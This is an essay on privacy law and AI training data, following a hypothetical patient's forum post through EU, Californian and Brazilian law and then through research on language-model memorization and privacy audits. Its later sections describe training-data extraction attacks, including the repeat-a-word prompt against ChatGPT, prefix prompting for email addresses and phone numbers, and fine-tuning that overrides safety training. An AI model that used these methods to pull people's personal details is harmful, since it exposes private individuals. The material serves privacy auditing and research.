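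The stewardship licence would fit Ana's forum better than a payment scheme. *Terms of Care* (2026) explores how disability communities could turn their shared priorities into enforceable licence terms, and patients could do something similar. They might allow training on accounts of side effects, require the removal of names and towns, and forbid using the resulting model to estimate a person's health. The last term would protect applicants who had never visited the forum, which Ana's consent cannot do.

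But such a licence binds only those who accept it. Te Hiku can require a signature because it controls access to its software. Ana's forum was open to everyone, so the crawler's operator signed nothing. *Terms of Care* also notes that community methods suit local settings, while AI systems operate globally. Even if every patients' forum blocked crawlers, a model could still learn much about the illness from medical textbooks.

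### Who speaks for the group

TattooView affects both the people whose pictures train the software and the people the police use it on. A trust of tattoo enthusiasts would represent Adam, who is in the first group, but not Ben, who is in the second. Viljoen accepts that private trusts generally have this defect, because they pool the rights of people who give data and rarely include the people on whom companies use the results. A patients' trust would have the same problem with applicants who have never posted and with relatives who share an inherited illness.

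Te Hiku has an easier task because tribes already have institutions and leaders, and most Māori record a tribal affiliation in the census. Kukutai adds that tribes have considerable political and economic power, partly because of settlements based on an 1840 treaty with the British Crown. Users of a patients' forum may know one another only by username. The moderators could hold a vote, but users who had recovered, died or stopped visiting would not take part, and the company that hosts the site could ignore the result.

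An elected government does not represent everyone its data practices affect. US immigration agencies bought location data that a broker had drawn from games and weather apps, and used them to find and arrest people suspected of being in the country illegally. Those people could not vote for the government that did this. Viljoen understands democracy as people relating as equals, which a majority can violate, and so would condemn the practice. This standard is attractive, but a body other than the majority would have to apply it.

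### Dissenters and the rights they would keep

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), a brief from the Māori data sovereignty network, states that in some contexts "collective Māori rights will prevail over those of individuals", but does not list those contexts. It also makes free, prior and informed consent the basis for collecting and using data about Māori. These two principles can conflict when one member wants to withhold data that the group has decided to share, or when another wants to share data that the group protects. Viljoen's pregnancy example also involves both kinds of disagreement, since limiting the collection of early pregnancy data would protect Amy but might stop other women from using an app they like.

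In a footnote, Viljoen still keeps an individual right against being singled out or re-identified by processing meant to reveal trends across a population, and rights over biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. If the forum's members voted to share their posts for training, Ana could therefore insist that nobody be able to trace her posts to her, but not that the developer leave them out. This division seems sensible because details that identify her expose her in particular, while her description of side effects, once anonymous, adds almost nothing to what a model could infer about her anyway.

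EU law gives groups less power than that. When the EU was drafting its Data Governance Act, critics argued that letting people hand their rights to a data institution would breach fundamental rights. The preamble of the 2022 Act states that data protection rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. A patients' cooperative can advise its members and negotiate for them, but it cannot outvote a member who asks for erasure. By Viljoen's reasoning, this individual control makes it harder to build complete datasets for public purposes. New Zealand's Privacy Act does not recognize collective privacy rights, and Kukutai thinks that for now the tribes' best defence may be Māori communities themselves.

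The German census shows what could be lost if individual rights gave way to collective decisions. An elected parliament passed the 1983 census law for public purposes, which is close to what Viljoen asks for, but it took complaints from individual citizens to stop the comparison with local registers. Viljoen could reply that a good collective institution would have had safeguards against this from the start. But the West German parliament did not provide them, and citizens got them only because each could go to court without first persuading a majority. Ana would need the same kind of right if most members of the forum voted to leave the names in.

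## What the law requires before personal data are used for training

Ana and the other forum members have little say in advance over whether a company trains on her post. In the EU, the developer itself judges whether its reasons for training outweigh her interests, and it must document that assessment and defend it if a regulator or court asks. If Ana lived in California, the state's main privacy statute would probably not cover her post, so the developer would not have to make this assessment.

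### The legitimate interests test

A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to pass a three-step test of interest, necessity and balance. The EDPB explained in its 2024 opinion how regulators should check each step for AI models.

The *interest* must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example. A commercial interest can also be legitimate if the law does not forbid it, as the EU's Court of Justice held in October 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. Nearly every chatbot developer will therefore pass this step.

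*Necessity* means that the processing serves the interest and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. If a developer could build the same model without personal data, using personal data is not necessary. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with invented ones, which it considers particularly suitable for language models. So the developer could not argue that it needs Ana's name, only that it cannot reliably replace the names of private individuals across billions of pages while keeping those of politicians and authors. Necessity therefore depends partly on how good the filters are.

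The tennis association could have asked its members before selling their details, and the Court of Justice treated this as a less intrusive alternative. The developer has no such relationship with Ana, so asking her is not a realistic option. The lack of a relationship therefore helps the developer show necessity but counts against it in the next step.

The *balance* compares the developer's interest with the interests and rights of the people in the data. Regulators look at the kind of data, the scale and manner of the processing, and the possible consequences for those people. Ana's post contains health data under her real name, and the EDPB lists discrimination at work among the possible consequences. It also warns that indiscriminate scraping may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves, much as the German census judges feared. Regulators also consider benefits, including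 better access to healthcare information.

Much of the balance depends on whether people could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB names several factors, which the table applies to Ana.

| Factor | Ana's post | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data were public | Anyone could read the post without an account | The developer |
| Relationship between the person and the controller | Ana has never dealt with the developer | Ana |
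| Nature of the service | A forum where patients advise one another | Ana |
| Context in which the data were collected | A crawler copied the thread without telling its members | Ana |
| Source and its privacy settings | The forum was open, perhaps with no members-only option | Unclear |
| Further uses of the model | Anyone can ask it anything, including an employer asking about Ana | Ana |
| Whether the person knows the data are online | Ana does, because she posted them; if her sister had posted them, she might not | The developer, unless the sister was the uploader |

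The EDPB gives the factors no weights, so a regulator cannot decide by counting them. It does say that a paragraph in a privacy policy is not enough to make people expect a use of their data. This matters to Ana, who had no reason to read the policy of a company she had never heard of.

The date at which to judge her expectations is also uncertain. The GDPR's preamble refers to what people can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". In 2014 almost nobody expected a forum post to train a chatbot, but a developer that downloads the 2014 crawl in 2026 could argue that it collects the data in 2026, when most people have heard of chatbots. This argument seems weak, because expectations matter because people can act on them, and Ana cannot use what she knows now to change what she chose to write in 2014 or to remove the copy from the archive.

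If the balancing test goes against the developer, it can add safeguards to change the result, but they must go beyond what the law already requires. The EDPB's examples include leaving time between collecting a dataset and training on it so that people can object, honouring erasure requests that the GDPR would let the developer refuse, and offering an unconditional opt-out. The opt-out goes further than the GDPR's ordinary right to object. Except when objecting to direct marketing, people must give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the controller may refuse if it has compelling grounds.

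On these criteria, a developer that trained on Ana's post as she wrote it and offered her no way to object should fail the test. If it removed her name and town, left time for objections and tested the model for leaks, it would probably pass.

### Health data on a public page

Even if the developer passes the test, using Ana's diagnosis also requires an exception to the separate ban on processing special-category data. The developer might rely on the exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, but in a 2023 case about Facebook the Court of Justice held that the person must have explicitly chosen to make them public, in full knowledge of the facts.

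Ana may have made that choice if the forum told her that anyone could read her post, but not if she thought she was writing only to other members. If her sister wrote the post, the exception cannot apply, because Ana has made nothing public. The Court has also read the exception narrowly. In October 2024 it held that when Max Schrems, the Austrian activist who founded noyb, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, this did not allow Meta to use other data about it.

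A crawler collects posts by patients and by their relatives without distinguishing between them, so developers need another answer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, offer one based on a 2019 case. In that case, the Court of Justice held that a search engine must respect the ban on processing special-category data within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine cannot check every page in advance, so it could hardly operate without this qualification. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning may cover a developer that collects such data incidentally, if the developer takes measures to avoid collecting and disseminating them.

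This would help a developer that found one post about an illness on a large discussion site, but it would help much less with Ana's forum, where nearly every thread is about someone's health. The EDPB's earlier opinion suggested excluding websites on particularly sensitive subjects. The lawfulness of training on Ana's diagnosis may therefore depend on whether the developer checked its list of websites before crawling them or downloading someone else's crawl.

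### The draft guidelines on scraping

Under the draft guidelines, a developer should decide before scraping which sources it needs, leave out sites used mainly by minors, and avoid sites that clearly object to scraping. It should then filter out details with a recognizable format, such as telephone numbers, and anonymize or pseudonymize the rest where feasible. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm's commentary, explains that signals such as robots.txt now affect the balancing test because they help show what people on a site can expect. This would help Ana only if the developer checked the forum's current robots.txt, since someone who takes the 2014 copy of the forum from the archive could miss an objection added in 2023.

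The draft also covers whether the developer must tell Ana. The GDPR normally requires controllers to inform people whose data they obtain from other sources, but makes an exception where this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer gathers social media pages and forum posts up to 20 years old that contain no direct identifiers, and may publish a notice on its website instead of contacting each person. One safeguard in the example is leaving out pages on which people are directly identifiable, so a developer that followed it would drop Ana's post, or at least her name.

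In a contrasting example, a developer fine-tunes a model on discussions among 5,000 members of a closed group, with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them. The developer thus owes more to people it can easily reach. This is sensible, but it is awkward that a company that collects text from everywhere can know so little about each person that it need not write to anyone.

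The EDPB partly makes up for this by recommending that developers publish a searchable list of the addresses of scraped pages, with the dates of collection. Ana could then look up the forum. But publishing such a list is only good practice, and she would still have to know which developers' lists to search.

Lawyers who have reviewed the draft agree that it treats legitimate interests as the realistic ground for scraping. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* describes consent as effectively ruled out, but the bar for lawful scraping as still high. Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* notes that a developer which adopts no safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interests, and mentions the EDPB's example of a voice-cloning tool. The EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

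### Meta in Cologne

The best-known court decision on this test concerned Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI models on Europeans' public posts, then paused the plan when the Irish regulator objected. The regulator then asked the EDPB for the opinion described above. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its chatbot, but not their private messages. Users could object through a form, without giving reasons, or make their posts private.

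The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta, which the court refused on 23 May 2025 after a short hearing. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing AI and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. It thought that training the model only on data without any personal content would not give comparable results.

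In balancing the interests, the court gave weight to the fact that the posts were public and that search engines could already find many of them. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards. Meta had notified users in its apps and by other means, had given them time to object, and would remove identifiers such as full names and email addresses before training. The judges accepted that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans in 2024 could not have expected this use, but still found that Meta's interest prevailed.

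The association also objected that the posts would include special-category data about people who had never agreed to anything. The court relied on the 2019 search engine case and reasoned that, when collection is untargeted, the ban on processing such data takes effect when the affected person asks for removal. The EDPB's later draft is stricter because it makes the developer's own precautions a condition. The court also found no breach of the Digital Markets Act's ban on combining data from different services, because Meta would not link a user's Facebook data with that user's Instagram data.

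The judgment was final, but the court reached it in emergency proceedings, where judges examine the facts only briefly. Meta started training as planned. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who had opened an urgent procedure against the company, dropped it a few days later in favour of a common European approach. The Irish regulator let the training proceed and asked Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a similar application by a Dutch foundation because it saw no urgency.

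The Cologne judgment would give only limited support to a developer that scraped Ana's post. Meta could notify its users, who could act on the notice through their existing accounts. Ana got no notice and has no account with the developer. The court did let Meta use old posts even though nobody could have expected that use, which helps the developer, but it reached this result with names removed and an opt-out in place.

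If Ana's sister had written about her on Facebook, Ana would be worse off than Meta's users, because she could not make her sister's post private and the notices would have gone to her sister.

### The Digital Omnibus

Judges and regulators have worked this out from a general phrase in the GDPR, but the European Commission wants the text to mention AI. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law proposed on 19 November 2025, contained an Article 88c. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the article would confirm legitimate interests as a ground for developing and operating AI systems. The Commission kept the balancing test, listed safeguards that include an unconditional right to object, and proposed an exception for special-category data that remain in AI training data despite efforts to avoid them.

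In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS supported the article on AI, provided that lawmakers added safeguards, according to the news agency Agence Europe (2026). White reports that they were much more critical of the Commission's narrower definition of personal data.

The member states' governments in the Council were at first more sceptical than the regulators. A compromise text of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed Article 88c, and another of 21 May deleted it. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), the May text removed three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms, including Article 88c. Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, could not broker an agreement.

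Ireland took over in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft brought the rule back as Article 88bis. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it. Schrems warned in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. On 21 October the Council nevertheless adopted a negotiating position that includes the article.

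Under the terms summarized in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. They must still meet the balancing test, which is part of that ground. Safeguards and the existing right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Special-category data may be in the training data only incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them or, if it cannot, keep them out of the model's answers.

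The Council also added a rule under which pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces a person's name, would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person. Suppose the forum's operator replaced usernames and real names with numbers, kept the key, and sold the posts to a developer. The GDPR might then not apply to the developer's copy. Ana's post would probably remain personal data, though, because her home town and rare diagnosis could still identify her, but a post by a patient in a large city might not.

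Companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, and the article refers to that existing ground without abolishing its balancing test. I think noyb therefore overstates the change when it says the article would automatically make almost any use of data "in the context of AI" lawful, including data that people entered decades ago. However, a court could take the new wording as a sign that lawmakers expect the developer to usually win.

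noyb is on firmer ground in saying that the article adds little protection, since the right to object and the duty to take safeguards already exist in the GDPR. The Commission had at least proposed an unconditional objection, whereas the Council's reference is to the ordinary one, which the company can contest. "In the context of AI" is also a broad phrase, and a company that added a language model to its old advertising system might try to use it.

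The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, quoted by White, defended the mandate in more general terms, saying that it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" while keeping established policy goals. The Council describes the changes as clarifying the lawful ground and the need for safeguards. Neither statement addresses noyb's objection that people who have never used an AI company's products would have to defend themselves against it. In reply to the economic argument, noyb says that large American companies would benefit most, because they hold the most data and have the capital to use them.

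Accounts of Germany's vote on the mandate conflict. noyb wrote that Germany had supported it, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported for the news site netzpolitik.org that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it. Rudl is more likely to be right, because Rudl names the dissenting governments and gives reasons from German government circles, whereas noyb mentions Germany only in passing. But the German complaints that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, not the article on AI. Germany could therefore have voted against the package and still favoured the part that noyb was attacking.

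None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. A joint draft by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The final article could therefore be stricter than the Council's version.

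### California and Brazil

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and the strongest state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has a different starting point from the GDPR. It lets companies collect most personal information without consent if they give notice, and lets people opt out of the sale of that information. The Act's definition of personal information excludes "publicly available" information.

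The exemption originally covered only government records. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that extended it to information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. Ana's forum was open to everyone, so a developer could easily believe that of her post. For the same reason, the statute's extra protection for sensitive information does not cover her diagnosis.

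If Ana's sister had written the post, Ana would probably do no better in California, which also exempts information made available by someone to whom a person disclosed it without restricting it to a specific audience. Ana would have to show that she had told her sister in confidence. In the EU, her sister's authorship would make the developer's case harder.

Two newer California laws do not close the gap. Since January 2025, the privacy statute has stated that personal information can exist inside AI systems that can output it. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to publish summaries of their training data, including whether the data contain personal information. Both laws use the same definition of personal information, so a developer could train on thousands of named patients' public posts and correctly report that the posts contain none.

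The case for the exemption rests mainly on free speech. In 2011 the US Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescription records for marketing. Americans generally need no permission to repeat what others have said in public, and it would be odd to require a historian to get it. The argument is weaker for training, because a developer copies billions of pages without reading them, whereas a historian chooses what to repeat and is responsible for it. California's exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without a person's knowledge.

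Brazil's 2018 data protection law takes an intermediate position. It does not require consent for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but they keep their other rights. Anyone who uses publicly accessible data must also consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making them available. The purpose of Ana's post was to get advice from other patients.

Brazil's data protection authority applied the law to Meta's training plans nearly a year before the Cologne judgment. On 2 July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais a day. It objected that Meta relied on legitimate interests, which Brazilian law does not accept as a ground for processing sensitive data, informed users poorly, made opting out difficult and used children's data. At the end of August it let Meta resume after the company promised clearer notices,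 a simpler objection form and the exclusion of minors. Meta's Brazilian and German users thus ended up with much the same protection, although the Brazilian authority had first stopped the training and the Cologne court had declined to.

### Consent, opt-out, free use and licences

A rule requiring Ana's consent would come closest to the control version of the dignity view, especially if she could withdraw it later. Schwartz's property scheme would also require the developer to ask her. Some laws require consent for particular data or uses, but the EU, California and Brazil do not make it a general condition for training on public text. The practical reason is that nobody can find all the people who wrote billions of pages, which is also a problem for the property view.

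An *opt-out* also gives the person a choice, but the developer can use the data unless the person objects. Suppose nine people in ten never respond to a notice. If the developer needs permission, it can use at most a tenth of the posts. If people have to object, it can use at least nine-tenths, even though their preferences are the same. Supporters of an opt-out would say that most people who do not respond do not mind, and that their posts help to make a model useful to everyone. Silence is some evidence of this when people have seen a clear notice, as many of Meta's users had, but it is no evidence about Ana, who has not seen one.

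Opt-outs also work poorly for scraped data. If 20 developers use the archive, Ana must find and write to all 20, and then to any other company that starts using it. She has to give each of them her name and the forum's address so they can recognize her post, which reveals the information she wanted them to forget. A single public register that all developers had to check would reduce this work, but it would need strict protection because it would list people with information they want to keep private.

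The *legitimate interests* test is closest to contextual integrity. Its list of expectations largely matches Nissenbaum's parameters, including the relationship between the parties and the setting in which people shared the data. Unlike contextual integrity, the test leaves the first assessment to the developer, which has a stake in the conflict, and most people in the data will never see the result. Expectations can also shift just because companies ignore them for long enough, as Austin predicted in objecting to Nissenbaum. Brazil's wording avoids some of this, because the reason Ana's forum was open in 2014 does not change when scraping becomes common.

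California's rule allowing *free use* of public data follows none of the three theories in its modern form. It is closest to Warren and Brandeis's 1890 view that people give up their privacy in whatever they publish themselves. That view was reasonable when publishing meant a deliberate act such as printing a pamphlet, but it is hard to apply to a patient who typed a question to other patients on an open page.

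The property view would require *licensing*, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would move American law in that direction. Where licences for user posts already exist, the money mostly goes to the site. In February 2024 Reuters reported that the discussion site Reddit had agreed to let Google train on its users' posts for about $60 million a year. Reddit could sell access because it controls the site. If Ana's forum made a similar deal, the payment would likewise go to its operator instead of her.

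noyb's word "expropriation" also belongs to the property view. The Council's article would work like a liability rule with the price of Ana's data set at nothing, except that she could still object, whereas Taney could not refuse the government his house. As a description of the legal change, the word is therefore too strong. As a complaint that companies will profit from people's posts without paying them, it is accurate, but that was already true before the Council voted.

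## What models memorize about people, and how audits measure it

A developer is more likely to pass the EU's balancing test if it has checked its model for leaks. In Ana's case, auditors have to find out whether the chatbot can name her illness, how often it does so, and whether the answer comes from her post or is a guess. They have to work this out from the model's replies or, if they have access, from the probabilities behind the replies.

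### Three definitions of memorization

*Verbatim* memorization is the simplest kind to test. The auditor splits a passage of training text in two, gives the model the first part (the *prefix*) and lets it continue with the most probable token at every step. If the continuation matches the rest of the passage exactly, the model has memorized it. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), this is the standard measure in research and in companies' reports on new models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) counts text as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens match, which makes coincidence unlikely. If Ana's diagnosis is only three tokens long, it can't meet that threshold on its own.

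*Probabilistic* memorization takes into account that chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the three tokens of Ana's diagnosis probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, it will produce the diagnosis in one answer out of a hundred on average. The verbatim test would probably miss this, because another token is likely to be more probable at the second or third step. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) therefore counts a text as extractable if n queries to the model have a probability of at least p of producing it at least once.

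*Counterfactual* memorization is how much better models predict a text when they were trained on it than when they were trained on everything else. If most members of the forum have the same illness, a model that never saw Ana's post might still complete her sentence correctly, and her post would have added little. This definition comes closest to the question of causation that a court would care about. Testing it directly would take the same leave-one-out comparison as measuring the post's value, which requires a prohibitive amount of compute.

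For personal details, the exact wording matters less than the link between a person and a fact. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, treats personal data in a model as an association between a person, a property and a value, which someone can recover by querying the model. In Ana's case these are her name, "medical condition" and the illness. If a model's output reveals to an employer that Ana is ill, the model has retained the link, even if it cannot reproduce a line of her post.

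### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of passages with OpenAI's GPT-2. They ranked the passages by several signs of memorization, checked 1,800 of the highest-ranked ones, and found that 604 came from the training data. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) notes that the leaked text included names and phone numbers.

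Chatbots are harder to test because developers train them to answer questions, not to continue whatever text they receive. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues got round this by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes stopped repeating the word and printed passages from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in queries. *Retracing the Past* reports that the group also showed that fine-tuning a commercial model can override its safety training and make it print training data. Both models are long obsolete, but the results still matter to auditors because ChatGPT had looked safe in ordinary use while its weights held far more training text than its normal answers revealed.

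### Recovering contact details from open models

More recent tests use models with public training data, so researchers can check whether a leaked detail is real. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested seven older open models with 70 million to 6 billion weights. The training data of all seven include Enron's emails, which became public after the American energy company collapsed. In 63 runs of 5,000 prompts each, the researchers recovered 1,843 real email addresses and 1,091 real phone numbers.

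The attack needed almost no prior knowledge. Given an email header with every field empty, GPT-J, the largest model, produced an average of 374 real addresses per run, compared with 413 when given the opening words of real Enron emails.

Repetition mattered most. The table groups the addresses by how often they occur in the training data.

| Occurrences in the training data | Addresses in the group | Recovered in at least one run | Share recovered |
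|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

Each further occurrence strengthens the effect of training, and an address in an email signature comes back with every message and every quoted reply.

On these figures, a post that occurs once is fairly safe, but Ana's may occur many times. FineWeb's compilers did not remove copies of a page that came from different crawls, so a forum thread that stayed online for ten years could be in the dataset dozens of times.

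Larger models also produced more real addresses. Four of the models had the same design and were trained on the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their number of weights. With blank headers, the one with 160 million weights produced 6 real addresses per run, and one about nine times larger produced 263. More weights give a model more room for details that do not help it predict anything else.

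*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that a model retains a password that appears once in its training data better when the dataset is smaller. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, which lowers the risk that they memorize Ana's data, but they also have far more weights than the models in these experiments, which raises it.

The remaining factor is the prompt, which may be the most important one for Ana. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) collected email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles from scraped blogs, forums and news pages. Ana's post reached the developer in a similar way. They gave seven models the 200 tokens that came before each detail, because shorter prefixes are less likely to work. GPT-J completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses correctly, or 15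 per cent. The 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, a newer model from Meta, completed 7 per cent, although Meta has not confirmed that it trained the model on these pages.

They then reworded the prompts in English while keeping the meaning. For email addresses and Twitter handles, the number of correct completions fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. When they reworded the prompts in another language, it fell to about a tenth. Faithful translation reduced correct completions much less. Llama completed about 90 per cent as many handles from French, Italian or Spanish prompts as from English ones, so a developer that tests its model only in English could miss leaks that a user finds in Italian.

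An employer who types in Ana's name and town does not have 200 tokens of her post, and anyone who did have them would probably have the diagnosis too.

### Memorized or completed from a hint

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think many reported leaks are pattern completion. If a prompt mentions Maria Rossi, a model can guess maria.rossi@gmail.com without having seen the address. They tested three multilingual models on training text in 32 languages and measured how much of each detail was already in the prompt. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed only 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. When it completed an address correctly, the prompt already contained about 90 per cent of it on average, compared with 50 per cent when it failed. For many of the phone numbers it completed,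 the prompt included a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by one or two digits. Without such hints, the success rate was close to zero in every language.

This is a good reason to distrust raw counts, but the method also excludes some real memorization. A model may have memorized an address that resembles its owner's name, and Luo and colleagues' test cannot distinguish this from a guess. Their explanation also fits the Enron results less well, because a blank header contains no hints about anyone. Makhlouf and colleagues concede that a model could have invented some real addresses by following the company's usual pattern of first name and surname, and company phone numbers often share their first digits. But such guessing would not easily explain why addresses that occurred 50 times leaked about 160 times as often as addresses that occurred once. The results of both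 studies make sense if models memorize details that occur very often and mostly guess the rest.

A person's name can help someone guess their email address but gives hardly any clue to a diagnosis. If a chatbot correctly names Ana's illness given only her name and town, guessing is a good explanation if the illness is common but a poor one if it is rare.

### A test on ordinary people

Most of these experiments use small or old models, because researchers need to know the training data. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested commercial chatbots instead. Their tool prompts a model with sentences such as "Jane Doe lives in", followed by two letters, and has it complete the last word. Some letter pairs begin the right answer and others are random. If the model keeps returning the same answer regardless of the letters and wording, the tool reports a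 strong association between that answer and the name.

One audit tested its method on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's birth dates with a precision of at least 83 per cent, too high for guesswork. In a second test, 303 people in 19 EU countries looked up details about themselves in GPT-4o. Among those who checked each detail, the model was right about sex for 94 per cent, eye colour for 72 per cent and birth date for 4 per cent. Nine people checked their medical condition, and the model was wrong for all nine.

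That is mildly reassuring for Ana, especially since the tool makes the task easier by supplying the first letters. But nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, since a model that was right a quarter of the time would get all nine wrong in about one test out of thirteen. Ana also published her illness next to her name, and it's possible that none of the nine did. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then.

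### How an audit works

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the developer's chatbot leaks Ana's diagnosis. The auditor begins by *choosing targets*. Ana's diagnosis is one, but a single person's result is weak evidence about the model, so the auditor adds posts by other patients on the forum and records how often each post occurs in the training data. The targets should include posts that occur many times, since these are the most likely to leak.

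Next the auditor *writes the prompts*. Some should make extraction as easy as possible, such as Ana's post up to the word before the diagnosis. Others should be questions that an employer or a neighbour might ask, in several wordings and languages. The auditor has to turn off the chatbot's web search, because otherwise the chatbot may find the thread on the forum's site, and the audit would test the search engine instead of the weights.

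The auditor then samples many answers. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the diagnosis, the chance that 10,000 independent answers all miss it is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the diagnosis appears at least once about 63 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the auditor needs about 30,000 answers. An auditor who asks 10,000 times and never sees the diagnosis can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance per answer is below about 3 in 10,000. An auditor with access to the model's token probabilities can multiply them to calculate that chance without sampling.

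A single hit in 10,000 answers is less of a threat to Ana's privacy than it seems. The auditor knows which illness to look for, but an employer who somehow collected 10,000 answers would see the right illness mentioned once among thousands of refusals and wrong answers.

Counting leaks also needs care, because models invent details that look real. In Makhlouf and colleagues' tests, one model wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses per run, and only 27 of them were in the Enron data. Auditors should exclude anything the prompt already contained and report leaks as a share of the items they tested. Nazare and colleagues, for example, tested 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. GPT-J completed 11 per cent of the handles and 16.5 per cent of the phone numbers, although the paper reports that models leak handles at far higher rates.

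### A baseline from unseen text

The last step is to *set a baseline*, without which auditors cannot distinguish memorization from accurate prediction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a model has memorized a text only if it produces that text more readily than comparable text it was not trained on. They tested a model with 32 billion weights on Wikipedia passages from before and after the end of its training data. Given 50 tokens, the model correctly completed the next ten for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on. By the same standard, 1.84 per cent of the later passages would also count as memorized, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be prediction. When the model had to complete 50 tokens instead of ten, the figures were 0.74 per cent and 0.04 per cent. Short matches are thus the least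 reliable evidence of memorization, which is a problem for audits of personal data because a diagnosis can be shorter than ten tokens.

For Ana, the auditor could collect 999 posts that patients wrote on the same forum after the model's training cutoff, and calculate how probable the model makes each author's diagnosis, given the name and town. Cooper and colleagues' rule then ranks Ana's score with the other 999. If the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, her score must be among the ten highest of the 1,000. With 999 comparison posts, the auditor cannot claim a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000.

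The comparison depends on how closely the posts match. If later patients quote earlier threads, the model may have seen some of the supposedly unseen text, which raises the threshold and makes the test too cautious. The method also requires the auditor to process the health data of 999 other patients. Invented patients would avoid this, but they would match real ones less well.

Cooper and colleagues use a different method to measure memorization of a single document, and all their examples are books. They compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, against a baseline of later books by the same authors. They found that the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and essentially nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorized text was practically impossible to extract. Some passages would likely take about 3 × 10²¹ queries to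 obtain, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They conclude that text should count as "extractable" only if it is above the baseline and can be obtained with a realistic number of queries.

The distinction also applies to a forum post, but these percentages don't, because famous novels are copied and quoted all over the web. Training on Ana's post might make the model far more likely to output her diagnosis, but the probability could still be so low that no employer would ever see it.

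### Planted test strings

A developer can avoid the problem of finding matched text by writing its own. Before training, it invents a set of strings, called *canaries*, then adds a randomly chosen half to the training data and holds out the rest. Because the split is random, any difference in how the model performs on the two halves comes from training. Random nine-digit numbers work well as canaries because a model can't predict them from general knowledge.

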